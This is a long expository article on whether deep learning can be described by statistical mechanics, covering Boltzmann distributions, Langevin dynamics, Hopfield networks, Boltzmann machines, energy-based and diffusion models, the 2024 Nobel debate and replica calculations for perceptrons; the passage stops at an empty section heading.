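# Deep learning and statistical mechanics: whether neural networks behave as physical systems

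## The statistical mechanics needed to follow the question

Statistical mechanics derives the behaviour of matter in bulk from probabilities over the arrangements of its parts. A flask of gas may hold some 10^23 molecules, too many to track individually. Merhav (2010) remarks in *Information Theory and Statistical Physics* that a full list of their positions and speeds would be virtually useless anyway, because people want to know the pressure or the temperature. Physicists therefore assign a probability to each arrangement and compute averages.

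Deep learning uses examples to train artificial neural networks, which are functions with very many adjustable numbers. It has shared equations with statistical mechanics for decades. *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks* (Pei, 2025) traces the link through John Hopfield's 1982 network, a model of memory that has the same mathematics as a magnet, and the Boltzmann machine, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed in 1985. Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Researchers have since applied the same mathematics to networks that were not designed as physical models, and some argue that it explains why trained networks do well on data they were not trained on. Judging that argument requires a few ideas from physics, all of which can be applied to systems without physical heat.

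### Energy, temperature and the partition function

A state is a complete description of a system: where every molecule is and how fast it moves, or which units of a network are on and which are off. An energy function attaches a number E to every state. The Boltzmann distribution then gives each state x the probability

p(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Z

where exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets, and T, the temperature, is a positive number. Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(−E/T) over all states; dividing by it makes the probabilities add to one. Physicists usually multiply T by a constant that converts kelvins into joules. Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, keeps that constant "for reasons of nostalgia" and treats the whole subject as a branch of probability theory, in which energy can be any function on the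 states.

The probabilities depend only on differences in energy. A state one unit of energy above another is less probable by the factor exp(−1/T), which is about 0.37 at T = 1 and about 0.000045 at T = 0.1. As T grows, all states approach equal probability. As T falls towards zero, the probability concentrates on the states of lowest energy, which share it equally.

Merhav derives the formula from a small system in contact with a very large one, the heat bath. Their total energy stays constant, and every joint arrangement is equally probable. If the small system takes up energy E, the bath has that much less, and the number of arrangements open to the bath is multiplied by exp(−E/T). The probability of the small system's state changes by the same factor. The factor has this form because 1/T is defined as the rate at which the logarithm of the number of arrangements rises with energy.

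Another derivation of the Boltzmann distribution uses entropy, S = −Σ p log p, instead of a heat bath. The sum runs over all states, so for N equally probable states S is log N. The mathematical physicist Baez (2024) describes entropy as the information that we lack about a situation and could in principle learn; a molecule of hydrogen gas at room temperature and pressure has about 23 bits of entropy. Among all distributions with a given average energy, the Boltzmann distribution has the most entropy. This argument applies to anything with a number attached to each state, so it is easy to use outside physics, though it loses some force there. For matter, the second law of thermodynamics supports the choice of maximum entropy, since the entropy of an isolated system does not fall. Elsewhere, Merhav concedes, the principle is heuristic.

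Z looks like a mere normaliser, yet physicists go to great lengths to compute it, because its logarithm yields the averages they are after. Write β for 1/T. Differentiating Z = Σ exp(−βE) with respect to β brings down a factor −E in every term, so

d(log Z)/dβ = −Σ E exp(−βE) / Z = −⟨E⟩

where ⟨E⟩ is the average energy. Differentiating again gives the variance of the energy. The free energy, F = −T log Z, equals ⟨E⟩ − TS, and so the entropy follows as well. Free energy also has a meaning of its own: of all the distributions that one could place on the states, the Boltzmann distribution has the lowest value of ⟨E⟩ − TS. The hard part is the sum. A network of 300 on/off units has 2^300 states, about 2 × 10^90, and no computer can add up that many terms one at a time.

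### One state against a hundred

In a system with one state of energy 0 and 100 states of energy 1, the low-energy state contributes exp(0) = 1 to Z at every temperature, and the 100 higher-energy states together contribute 100 exp(−1/T).

At T = 1 the group contributes 36.8 to Z, so Z is 37.8 and the group holds about 97% of the probability. The state of energy 0 is still the most probable single state, with 2.6% against just under 1% for each state in the group, but the group has far more states. At T = 0.1 the group contributes 0.0045 and holds under 1%. The group and the state of energy 0 are equally probable when 100 exp(−1/T) = 1, which gives T = 1/ln 100, or about 0.22.

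Comparing free energies gives the same result more quickly. The group has energy 1 and entropy log 100, about 4.6, so its free energy is 1 − 4.6T, while that of the lone state is 0. At T = 1 the group's free energy is −3.6, so the group is more probable than the lone state. At T = 0.1 it is +0.54, so the group is less probable. The differentiation rule also gives the correct average energy. Here log Z = log(1 + 100 exp(−β)), and minus its derivative at β = 1 is 36.8/37.8, or 0.97. This matches the average energy because 97% of the probability is at energy 1 and the rest is at 0.

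Suppose the system is larger, with an energy gap of 10 instead of 1 and 100^10 states in the group instead of 100. The balance point stays at T = 0.22. But at T = 0.25, the group now holds 99.8% of the probability, up from 65%. Merhav shows that, in general, nearly all the probability concentrates at the energy with the lowest free energy as the number of parts grows.

A neural network's weights, its adjustable numbers, vary continuously, so the sum over states becomes an integral, and a region's volume matters instead of the number of states in it. A broad region of weight space with slightly higher energy can then have a higher total probability than a narrow region with lower energy. Unlike a count, volume depends on the coordinates. Describing each weight by its cube, for example, can make the larger of two regions the smaller.

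### Equilibrium and Langevin dynamics

A probability distribution over a system's states is stationary if it stays the same as the system moves at random from state to state. Merhav's example is a system that steps from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1, repeatedly. If it is equally likely to start in any of the three states, it remains equally likely to be in any of them, so the distribution is stationary even though probability circulates in one direction. Equilibrium is a stronger condition, which physicists call detailed balance, under which every transition is as frequent as its reverse. A film of a system in equilibrium therefore looks the same when run backwards, unlike a film of the three-state cycle.

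The distinction matters because any stationary distribution p can be written as exp(−φ) by defining φ as −log p. Without detailed balance, φ need not be the energy that drives the motion, and knowing that energy is no longer enough to predict the distribution.

Langevin dynamics is a standard process whose equilibrium is the Boltzmann distribution. A point w takes small steps downhill, with a random kick at each one:

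new w = w − η∇E(w) + √(2ηT) ξ

Here ∇E, the gradient, is the slope of the energy in each direction, η is the step size, and ξ is a fresh draw from a bell curve of variance 1, independent for each direction. A calculation in one dimension shows why this works. The downhill pull carries probability at the rate −pE′, where E′ is the slope of the energy. The kicks spread probability from where it is high to where it is low at the rate −Tp′. These flows cancel at every point when p′/p = −E′/T, which gives p ∝ exp(−E/T). Since there is no net flow anywhere, detailed balance holds. The calculation requires equally strong kicks everywhere (and, in more dimensions, in every direction), and it is exact only for vanishingly small steps.

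At low temperature the Boltzmann distribution concentrates near the lowest energies, so researchers have long used Langevin dynamics to search for minima as well as to draw samples. How fast the dynamics get there is harder to determine. According to *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026), most earlier convergence proofs for neural networks either rely on the Boltzmann distribution or cover special regimes. The paper proves directly that the training loss converges for networks of finite width.

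### Networks, training and the posterior

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies what it receives by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Learning* (Bahri, Kadmon and colleagues, 2019) sets out the usual framework, in which a loss function penalises the gap between the network's output and the correct answer. The training loss is the average penalty over the training examples. The test loss is the average over all the examples the task might supply, which researchers can only estimate from examples they have held back. Generalisation is performance on examples outside the training set, and Bahri and colleagues measure the shortfall in generalisation as test error minus training error. Modern networks are often overparameterised, with enough weights to fit every training example, and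 it is far from obvious why such networks generalise at all.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a network by taking many small downhill steps on the loss, each computed from a random batch of examples. The learning rate scales each step, and the batch size is the number of examples used to compute it. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the slope, so SGD combines downhill motion with randomness, as Langevin dynamics does.

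Bayesian statistics approaches learning from another side. The statistician chooses a prior p(w), a distribution over weights that expresses how plausible each setting is before any data arrive, and multiplies it by the probability that each setting gives to the data. After normalisation the result is the posterior, p(w | data) ∝ p(w) Π p(xᵢ | w). This is exp(−E) with

E = −Σ log p(xᵢ | w) − log p(w)

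The first term is the log-loss summed over the observed examples, where the loss on each example is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave it. The second term comes from the prior. The posterior is therefore a Boltzmann distribution at T = 1. If both terms are divided by the number of examples, N, the temperature becomes 1/N. A bell-shaped prior turns the second term into a penalty on the squares of the weights, called weight decay.

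Langevin dynamics with this energy draws samples from the posterior. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) gives the derivation for a two-layer network trained by full-batch gradient descent with weight decay and Gaussian noise of uniform strength. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) gives the same correspondence for a squared loss, with the noise strength as the temperature.

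Computing the slope over all the data at every step is slow, so Welling and Teh's *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2011) uses random batches instead. Each step takes n of the N examples, scales up the batch's part of the gradient by N/n, and injects random noise whose variance equals the step size ε. The choice of batch adds its own noise, with variance ε²V/4, where V is the variance of the batch gradient. Making the steps ten times smaller cuts the injected variance tenfold and the batch variance a hundredfold. As ε shrinks towards zero, the batch noise therefore becomes negligible compared with the injected noise, and the process approaches Langevin dynamics. But the steps must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, or the weights could stop short of the probable regions.

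Welling and Teh tried the method on a problem with two parameters and 100 data points, whose posterior has two separate peaks. With batches of a single example and 10,000 passes through the data, the samples closely matched the posterior, and the dominant source of noise changed from the batches to the injected noise as the theory predicts. The method explores slowly once the steps are small. Their argument does not apply to ordinary SGD, whose only randomness is the batch noise that their method makes negligible.

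### Where a Boltzmann distribution may enter

The word "state" is ambiguous for a neural network. Pei's dictionary of corresponding terms matches the spins of a magnet, each of which points up or down, with artificial neurons, and the couplings between spins with weights. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) instead matches spins with weights. Both choices are sensible, but the first concerns a distribution over the states of the neurons and the second a distribution over the weights.

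A designer can build the Boltzmann distribution into a network's states or outputs. The units of a Boltzmann machine switch on and off at random under a rule that leads their states to follow this distribution. Many ordinary classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores z into probabilities exp(z)/Σ exp(z), which is a Boltzmann distribution with energy −z and T = 1. Finding the formula in such a network is not a discovery about learning, because the designer put it there. Bahri and colleagues call training a model of this kind an inverse problem. Physicists usually start from the energies and compute the typical states, whereas training starts from data, which serve as the typical states, and tries to find the energies.

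The posterior over an ideal Bayesian learner's weights is a Boltzmann distribution by definition, whatever the model. It is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, and the negative logarithm of that product is a sum that can be defined as the energy. Calculations that start from this distribution can be exact, but they describe a learner that draws its weights at random from the posterior. *Lecture notes* (2026), a course on the theory of neural networks, points out that the posterior represents an ensemble of trained networks, while an ordinary training run produces one.

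The claim that the weights SGD reaches follow a Boltzmann distribution is empirical and may be false. Several studies give SGD an effective temperature proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, although *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) lists rival definitions. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) hypothesises that SGD at a fixed learning rate minimises average training loss minus temperature times entropy, and that the temperature rises with the learning rate. Huang and Deng rely heavily on the physical picture, but they warn that batch noise generally varies with direction and with the weights, so SGD need not have a Boltzmann equilibrium. Testing the claim requires sampling weights from many training runs, or from many snapshots of a run that has settled.

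A positive result would still leave generalisation unexplained. If the energy is the training loss alone, two settings of the weights that fit the training data equally well have equal probability density, even if they perform differently on new examples. Settings that generalise better can therefore be more probable as a group only if they occupy more volume in weight space, which is how the group of 100 got its 97%.

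## Networks designed as physical models

Some networks have an energy function because their designers chose one and wrote the operating rules to fit it. Statistical mechanics applies exactly to the units of such a network, and physicists have calculated the network's properties as they would a magnet's.

### The Hopfield network

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, looked for a physical system that could serve as a memory. Given part of a stored item, or a corrupted copy of it, the system should settle into the whole item. Hopfield's network has N units, each on (V = 1) or off (V = 0), and a connection of strength w_ij between every pair of units i and j. At random moments each unit adds up the strengths of its connections to the units that are on. It switches on if the sum h is positive and off if h is negative. The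 energy of a state is

E = −Σ w_ij V_i V_j

where the sum runs over all pairs. If unit i changes by ΔV_i, the energy changes by −ΔV_i h_i. A unit switches on only when h is positive and off only when h is negative, so ΔV_i h_i is positive at every switch and the energy falls. The network has finitely many states, so the fall must end, and it ends in a state where no single switch would lower the energy further.

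The argument holds only if connections are symmetric, with w_ij equal to w_ji. Otherwise the energy depends on the average of the two strengths while the unit responds to only one, so switching the unit can raise the energy. When Hopfield simulated 30 units with random asymmetric connections, most runs still settled, but a few cycled between states or wandered chaotically around a single state.

This energy function is that of the Ising model, the standard simplified model of a magnet, with w_ij as the coupling between two spins. To store a set of patterns, Hopfield added 1 to w_ij for every pattern in which units i and j agree and subtracted 1 for every pattern in which they differ. The arithmetic is simplest if "off" counts as −1 instead of 0. Storing the single pattern (+1, +1, −1) in three units gives w₁₂ = 1 and w₁₃ = w₂₃ = −1, and the pattern has energy −3. Flipping the first unit gives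 the state (−1, +1, −1), which has energy +1. The first unit's sum is then 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, so it switches back to +1, which restores the pattern and its energy of −3. The mirror image (−1, −1, +1) also has energy −3, so the network unintentionally stores that state too.

### The storage limit

Each additional pattern interferes with recall of the others. In a network of 100 units storing 10 random patterns, the pattern being recalled contributes about 50 to a unit's sum, pushing it toward the correct value, and the other nine add random noise with a typical size of 21. The noise outweighs the signal for roughly one unit in 110. In Hopfield's simulations, all the patterns were almost always stable when 5 were stored. With 15, about half moved to a stable state with fewer than five errors and the rest ended in quite different states. Hopfield put the limit at about 0.15 N patterns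 for a network of N units.

Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, derived the limit from the energy function. They treated the network as a magnet at temperature T and calculated its free energy, averaged over random patterns, as N grows to infinity with a fixed number of patterns per unit. At zero temperature, states that closely resemble a stored pattern exist up to 0.138 patterns per unit. Just below that limit, about 1.5% of the units in such a state are wrong. Above it, the states disappear abruptly, which Bialek (2024), in *Moving boundaries*, calls a genuine phase transition. The calculation rests on an approximation that fails at very low temperatures, so the true limit may be slightly higher. Recalling every unit correctly requires fewer than N/(2 ln N) patterns, or about 72 for 1,000 units, compared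 with 138 under the 0.138 limit.

The value of 0.138 patterns per unit is a success for the physical description because Amit and colleagues derived it without fitting any constants, and it agrees with Hopfield's rough estimate from simulations. They also found that the stored patterns are the states of lowest energy only below 0.051 patterns per unit. Between 0.051 and 0.138, jumbled states that resemble none of the patterns have lower energy. Such states are typical of a spin glass, a magnet whose couplings have random signs. A Boltzmann distribution at low temperature would put nearly all its probability on them. The network works as a memory in this range because energy barriers, which grow in proportion to N, keep it from reaching the jumbled states. So even for this network, whose energy function is exact, the equilibrium distribution is not enough to predict what the network does.

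Hopfield returned to the storage problem in 2016 with Dmitry Krotov. The original energy is, up to a constant, minus the sum of the squared overlaps between the current state and each stored pattern. As Bialek recounts, replacing the square with a higher power n raises the capacity to the order of N^(n−1) patterns, and replacing it with an exponential makes the capacity grow exponentially with N. Energy-based descriptions now also apply to part of the transformer, the architecture of today's language models. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), one energy-lowering update of a modern Hopfield network is the same calculation as attention, the operation by which a transformer selects the relevant parts of its input. The equivalence covers only attention, and Bialek, who admires Hopfield's work, judges large language models "very far" from the Hopfield network.

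### The Boltzmann machine

A Hopfield network moves only downhill, so it stops at the first low point it meets. That suits a memory, in which every low point is a stored item, but it is a poor way to find the lowest point overall. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, kept the pairwise energy and made the units random. A unit switches on with probability

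1 / (1 + exp(−ΔE/T))

where ΔE is the energy that the network would save by having the unit on. A saving of 1 turns the unit on 73% of the time at T = 1 and 98% of the time at T = 0.25. As T approaches zero, the rule becomes Hopfield's. Left to run, the network reaches an equilibrium in which its states follow the Boltzmann distribution for E.

The purpose of the machine is to learn a distribution from examples. Visible units hold the data, and hidden units, which the data never set directly, help to capture regularities among the visible ones. Training adjusts the weights so that the freely running network produces visible states with the frequencies found in the data. At T = 1 the probability of a visible state v is the sum of exp(−E) over all settings of the hidden units, divided by Z. Differentiating its logarithm with respect to w_ij gives two terms, one from the sum and one from log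 Z, and the learning rule is their difference:

change in w_ij = ε (p_ij − p′_ij)

Here ε is a small step size, p_ij is the probability that units i and j are both on when the visible units are fixed to the data, and p′_ij is the same probability when the network runs freely. If two units are on together 60% of the time with the data fixed and 30% of the time when the network runs freely, their connection strengthens. It stops changing when the two probabilities are equal. Each change depends only on the two units the connection joins, yet it reduces the mismatch between the whole distributions of the data and the model.

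Ackley and colleagues use a parity rule to illustrate the need for hidden units. Suppose three visible units always have an even number on, with the four allowed states equally common. Each unit is then on half the time, and both units in any pair are on together a quarter of the time, as with three independent coin flips. A network without hidden units that starts as three independent coin flips already has the same pair probabilities as the data, so the learning rule changes nothing and the network doesn't learn the parity rule. A single hidden unit is enough to represent it.

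The algorithm was correct but, by its inventors' account, very slow. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), every learning step involves time-consuming simulations of two equilibria, one with the data held fixed and one without. The machine initially had little practical use.

### Ways round the partition function

The slowness comes from the partition function Z. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 binary values, so for a model of such images Z is a sum of 2^784 terms, about 10^236. Changing the weights changes Z, so the sum would have to be recomputed after each training step.

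The same obstacle faces any energy-based model, meaning one that assigns an energy to each possible data point and derives probabilities from those energies. The energy may come from a deep network instead of a list of pairwise connections. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) gives the general training gradient as the average slope of the energy with respect to the weights over the data, minus the same average over the model's own samples. For a pairwise energy, this reduces to the Boltzmann machine's rule. Drawing a sample does not require Z, since each random update depends only on energy differences, but reaching equilibrium can take a very long time if high-energy regions separate the low-energy ones.

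Contrastive divergence, which Hinton published in 2002, shortens the simulation by starting the network at a training example, running a few random updates, and using the result in place of an equilibrium sample. Learning then raises the energy of the states the network drifts to and lowers the energy of the data. The method is fast, but it follows only an approximate gradient, and it does not raise the energy of low-energy regions too far from the data for a short run to reach. Hinton used it to train restricted Boltzmann machines, which have connections only between visible and hidden units. The hidden units are therefore independent of each other when the visible units are fixed, and one pass updates them all. Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh trained such machines one at a time and stacked them to form deep networks that ordinary training could then refine. The Academy treats this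 as a milestone in the development of deep learning, although other methods later replaced it.

Score matching avoids simulation by training the model to match the score of the data distribution, which is the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the data point x. Since log p(x) = −E(x)/T − log Z, and Z does not depend on x, the model's score is −∇E(x)/T. A model with the correct score everywhere has the correct distribution. The method works poorly in regions with little data. If 90% of the examples form one cluster and 10% form another far away, the scores within each cluster are almost the same as they would be for a 50–50 split. The proportions noticeably affect the score only in the gap between the clusters, where there are few examples to learn from.

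The full sum can also be replaced by a sum over a short list. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, compares each image with the captions in the same training batch and normalises over that batch. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* notes that this estimate is biased when the batch is small.

The most drastic approach is to drop the partition function Z. In *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025) train a transformer to take a context and a candidate prediction and return an energy, which is low if the two fit together. To predict, the program starts from a random candidate and adjusts it to lower its energy, for as many steps as the user allows. Their models improved up to 35% faster than a strong conventional transformer as data, size and computation grew. They also gained 29% more than the conventional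 transformer from extra computation at prediction time on language tasks. In *OpenEBFM*, Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a related design in which the program first lowers the energy of an internal state and then generates the next word fragment from it. Their models beat GPT-style models on most of 26 tasks.

An unnormalised energy ranks candidates for the same context but does not give their probabilities. Energies for different contexts are not comparable, because each context has its own partition function Z, which is not computed. Such a design keeps little of statistical mechanics, since it predicts by lowering the energy, as Hopfield's network does, and uses neither temperature nor entropy. The gains are therefore evidence that training a learned energy is useful, but not that the network behaves like matter in equilibrium.

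### Diffusion models

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues took another route in 2015, in a paper titled *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*. Their diffusion models became the basis of many image generators. A fixed process gradually destroys each training image by shrinking the pixel values slightly and adding a little noise, over and over:

new x = √(1−δ) x + √δ ξ

where δ is small and ξ is fresh bell-curve noise. For small δ this is a step of Langevin dynamics with energy |x|²/2, temperature 1 and step size δ/2. Its equilibrium is a plain bell curve, and after enough steps the image has dissolved into it. A network then learns to run the process backwards, so that it can turn fresh noise into a new image.

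When each forward step adds little noise, the backward steps are tractable because they also have nearly bell-curve distributions. A bell curve has a known normaliser, so computing it doesn't require a sum over all images, and the network only has to supply the curve's centre. The centre depends on the score of the partly noised images, which a network can supply, up to a known factor, by predicting the added noise.

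Diffusion models predict the noise rather than the energy, so they provide no unnormalised likelihood during generation, as Gladstone and colleagues point out. Generating an image also takes many runs of the network, one for each backward step. Pei likens the backward process to a Langevin equation, and the comparison is close. But the designer chooses the temperature and energy of the forward process, and these choices do not determine how well the model generalises. A network that minimised the training loss perfectly would reproduce the training images, since the loss depends only on them. Diffusion models produce new images because real networks fall short of that minimum in a helpful way, which the thermodynamics of the noising process does not explain.

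### Softmax and temperature in language models

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. For each token in its vocabulary it computes a score, called a logit. The softmax then gives each token the probability exp(z/T)/Z. As in a classifier, the energy is minus the score, but here the user can choose T. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. The terms are exp(z/T):

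| Logit | Term at T = 1 | Probability | Term at T = 0.5 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.39 | 66.5% | 54.60 | 86.7% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 24.5% | 7.39 | 11.7% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 9.0% | 1.00 | 1.6% |
| Z | 11.11 | | 62.99 | |

Halving the temperature shifts probability towards the token with the lowest energy, as in a physical system. Here Z is a sum over the vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 terms, which a computer can easily add up at every step. Logistic regression and other classifiers avoid the difficulty of computing Z in the same way, by listing all the possible answers.

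The sum is short because the model chooses one token at a time. For the same reason, sampling each token at T = 0.5 is different from sampling whole texts from a Boltzmann distribution at T = 0.5. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the first is A or B with equal probability. After A the second token is certain, while after B ten tokens are equally likely. Token-by-token sampling at T = 0.5 still picks A half the time, because A and B have equal logits. A Boltzmann distribution over whole texts at T = 0.5 squares the probability of each text and renormalises. The one text that begins with A gets weight 0.25 and the ten that begin with B get 0.0025 each, so A has 91% of the probability. Computing this distribution for real texts would again require the intractable sum Z, which has about 10^470 terms for texts of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000.

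### Whether the Boltzmann form has any content

Finding the formula exp(−E/T)/Z in a system proves very little, because any distribution p without zeros can be written this way. The formula fits p at any positive T if E is defined as −T log p, which makes Z equal to 1. A bent coin that lands heads 90% of the time has a Boltzmann distribution at T = 1 with energies 0.105 for heads and 2.303 for tails, and also at T = 2 with both energies doubled. Describing the coin this way adds no physical knowledge of it, and the choice of temperature is arbitrary.

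The formula is informative when the energy is simple and is specified independently of the distribution it is supposed to explain. Ackley and colleagues give the parameter count for their machine. Ten visible units with no hidden units have 45 connections and 10 thresholds, or 55 parameters, while an arbitrary distribution over their 1,024 states needs 1,023. The network therefore cannot represent most distributions, including the one given by the parity rule. Simplicity alone does not make a model physical, since many useful statistical models have few parameters, but it does make the claim possible to refute. An independently specified energy also allows predictions about other conditions, such as how averages change with temperature, which would be impossible if E were redefined after each measurement.

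The Hopfield network meets this standard well, because the stored patterns fix its energy in advance and the storage limit can be calculated from it. The Boltzmann machine also meets it, because its energy has only pairwise terms. An energy-based model whose energy is a deep network is a weaker case. With enough weights the network can approximate almost any energy, so only its design and training restrict the distribution. The softmax of a language model has the least physical content of these. Its logits are the network's own output, and the probabilities depend on temperature as in a Boltzmann distribution only because the program divides the logits by T.

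The training loss qualifies as an energy function E for a network's weights because it is defined before training. If a researcher instead defines E to fit the measured distribution of trained weights, every training method yields a Boltzmann distribution.

### The 2024 Nobel Prize

In October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics to Hopfield and Hinton "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". The Academy's background paper links their work to physics mainly through the equations. The weighted sum of inputs to a neuron in Hopfield's network has the same form as the magnetic field that neighbouring atoms exert on an atom in Pierre Weiss's theory of magnets, and the network's energy function is the one physicists use for a ferromagnet. The paper describes the Boltzmann machine's parameter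 T as a "fictive temperature".

Several physicists objected to the Nobel Prize within hours. In Scientific American's *AI Comes to the Nobels*, the astrophysicist Jonathan Pritchard finds it "hard to see that this is a physics discovery", and the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder says the work belongs to computer science. The theoretical physicist Matt Strassler replies that it belongs to physics, mathematics, computer science and neuroscience together. Giorgio Parisi, who shared the 2021 physics prize for work that includes the theory of spin glasses, welcomes a wider idea of physics. In Fortune's *AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield win Nobel Prize for Physics* (2024), Hinton said, "I am not a physicist."

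Some of the disagreement is about which of the two laureates' work counts as physics. The physics blog 4gravitons' *Congratulations to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton* (2024) defines physics by training and departments. On that basis it accepts Hopfield's work and doubts Hinton's, since taking inspiration from a physical system is common in computer science. Citation data also favour Hopfield. Michael Szell, Yifang Ma and Roberta Sinatra, in a letter to *Nature* reprinted on the website of their research group, NERDS (2024), cite a 2015 analysis, co-authored by two of them, that placed Hopfield's 1982 paper among 3.2 million papers in non-physics journals whose citation patterns were indistinguishable from those of physics papers. This is a loose test, since it relies on citation patterns and millions of papers pass it.

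Bialek, a biological physicist and friend of Hopfield's, defines physics by its style of inquiry rather than its objects of study. Hopfield takes a similar view, and titled his Nobel lecture *Physics is a point of view*. On that definition, a theory of neural networks can be physics even if nothing in the network has a real temperature, but the definition doesn't settle whether the theory is true of a given network. The science writer Anil Ananthaswamy told Scientific American that the link with physics grew more tenuous with the feed-forward methods that made neural networks easier to train. In a feed-forward network, signals travel only from input to output, so it lacks the symmetric connections that Hopfield's energy function depends on. Any Boltzmann distribution in such a network's weights would have to come from training.

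## Exact calculations for idealised learners

Theorists can calculate how well a network generalises without following its training if they assume a distribution for its trained weights. The usual assumption is a Boltzmann distribution with the training loss as energy. Bahri and colleagues treat the weights as thermally fluctuating and the training data as quenched disorder, meaning randomness that stays fixed, such as the positions of impurities in a metal. The partition function Z then depends on the data, and a useful theory has to give the error for a typical data set.

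### The Gardner volume

Elizabeth Gardner began this programme in 1988 with the perceptron, a network with a single layer of weights that outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of Σ w_i x_i. She computed the volume of weight space in which the perceptron classifies every training example correctly, now called the Gardner volume. Only the direction of the weights affects the output, so each choice of weights can be treated as a point on a sphere. The first example rules out half of the sphere, and each further example rules out part of what remains. For random labels, Gardner found that no part of the sphere remains once there are more than two examples per weight. Thomas Cover had proved the same limit in 1965 by a counting argument.

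If the energy E is the number of misclassified examples, the Gardner volume is the partition function Z at zero temperature, which includes only the weights that fit every example. In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) extended the approach to temperatures above zero by assuming that noisy training leads to a Gibbs distribution. For tasks that the network cannot represent perfectly, they found that the error on new examples does not always rise with temperature, so some noise in training can help. The weights can also form a spin glass, with many equally good minima separated by high barriers.

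When the weights lie on a sphere, the solutions form a single convex region, which an algorithm can find quickly (Lucibello and Malatesta, 2025, *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*). If each weight is instead restricted to +1 or −1, the candidates are the corners of a cube, and a path between two solutions may have to pass through corners that do not fit the data.

### Teacher and student

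Random labels contain no rule to learn, so theorists study generalisation with two networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher has fixed random weights and labels P random inputs. The student, usually of the same design, is given the inputs and labels but not the teacher's weights. In the simplest version, the student's weights are drawn uniformly at random from the Gardner volume, which is equivalent to sampling from the Bayesian posterior under a uniform prior. The theory takes the number of weights N and the number of examples P to infinity while holding the ratio α = P/N fixed.

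For a perceptron the student's error depends on one number, the overlap between the student's weights w and the teacher's weights w*:

r = (1/N) Σ w_i w*_i

If the weight vectors have length √N, r is the cosine of the angle θ between them. Teacher and student give different outputs only for inputs in the wedge between their decision boundaries. A randomly directed input falls there with probability θ/π, so the error is arccos(r)/π. The error is 50% at an overlap of 0, 33% at 0.5, and still 14% at 0.9.

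Physicists call r an order parameter, meaning a quantity that summarises the state of a very large system, as magnetisation does for a magnet. The rest of the calculation finds r for a typical data set.

### Why the average is over log Z

Theorists average log Z over data sets, rather than Z, because the free energy and the quantities derived from it depend on log Z. Averaging Z gives a different result because each example multiplies Z, the volume of remaining weights, by a random factor. Suppose each of 100 examples is equally likely to leave 90% or 10% of the volume. The average factor is 0.5, so the average volume after 100 examples is 0.5^100, or about 8 × 10^−31. But a typical data set has about 50 factors of each kind and leaves (0.9 × 0.1)^50, or about 5 × 10^−53. The average is 22 orders of magnitude larger because a few unusually uninformative data sets dominate it. The logarithm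 of the volume is a sum of 100 terms, so its average is close to its typical value.

### The replica method

A logarithm of a sum is hard to average directly. The replica method, which comes from the theory of spin glasses, uses the identity

⟨log Z⟩ = lim (⟨Zⁿ⟩ − 1)/n as n → 0

where ⟨ ⟩ is the average over data sets. The identity holds because Zⁿ = exp(n log Z), which is close to 1 + n log Z when n is small. If Z is 1 or 100 with equal probability, for instance, ⟨log Z⟩ is 2.303. The expression on the right is 2.356 at n = 0.01 and 2.308 at n = 0.001.

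When n is a whole number, Zⁿ is the partition function of n separate students, or replicas, that face the same examples. Lucibello and Malatesta then take four steps:

1. Average Zⁿ over the random inputs. Each student's weighted sum of a random input follows a bell curve when N is large, and the sums of different students are correlated. The average therefore depends on the weights only through overlaps, namely r for each student with the teacher and q for each pair of students.
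2. Rewrite the average as an integral over the overlaps instead of the weights. The integrand is exp(N(G_S + αG_E)), where G_S counts the weight settings that have the given overlaps and G_E measures how many of them survive each example.
3. Keep only the largest value of the exponent, since for large N the integral concentrates there.
4. Guess that all students are interchangeable, so that every pair has the same q and every student the same r. Then treat n as a continuous number and let it go to zero.

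The last step is not rigorous. A formula derived for positive integers n can extend to n = 0 in more than one way, and the assumption that students are interchangeable, called replica symmetry, can be false. It fails for a perceptron with ±1 weights and random labels, where it gives a capacity of 1.27 labels per weight even though N such weights hold only N bits. Well before that point, the computed entropy becomes negative, which is impossible because entropy here is the logarithm of the number of solutions. Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard argued in 1989 that the capacity is the point where the entropy reaches zero, 0.833 labels per weight.

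Replica symmetry is a much safer assumption when teacher and student match. The student then has the correct model of how the data arose and lacks only the teacher's weights, so the teacher is statistically indistinguishable from a draw from the posterior. Two students drawn from the posterior therefore overlap with each other as much as each overlaps with the teacher (q = r). Physicists call this the Nishimori condition.

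### The sudden drop in the binary perceptron

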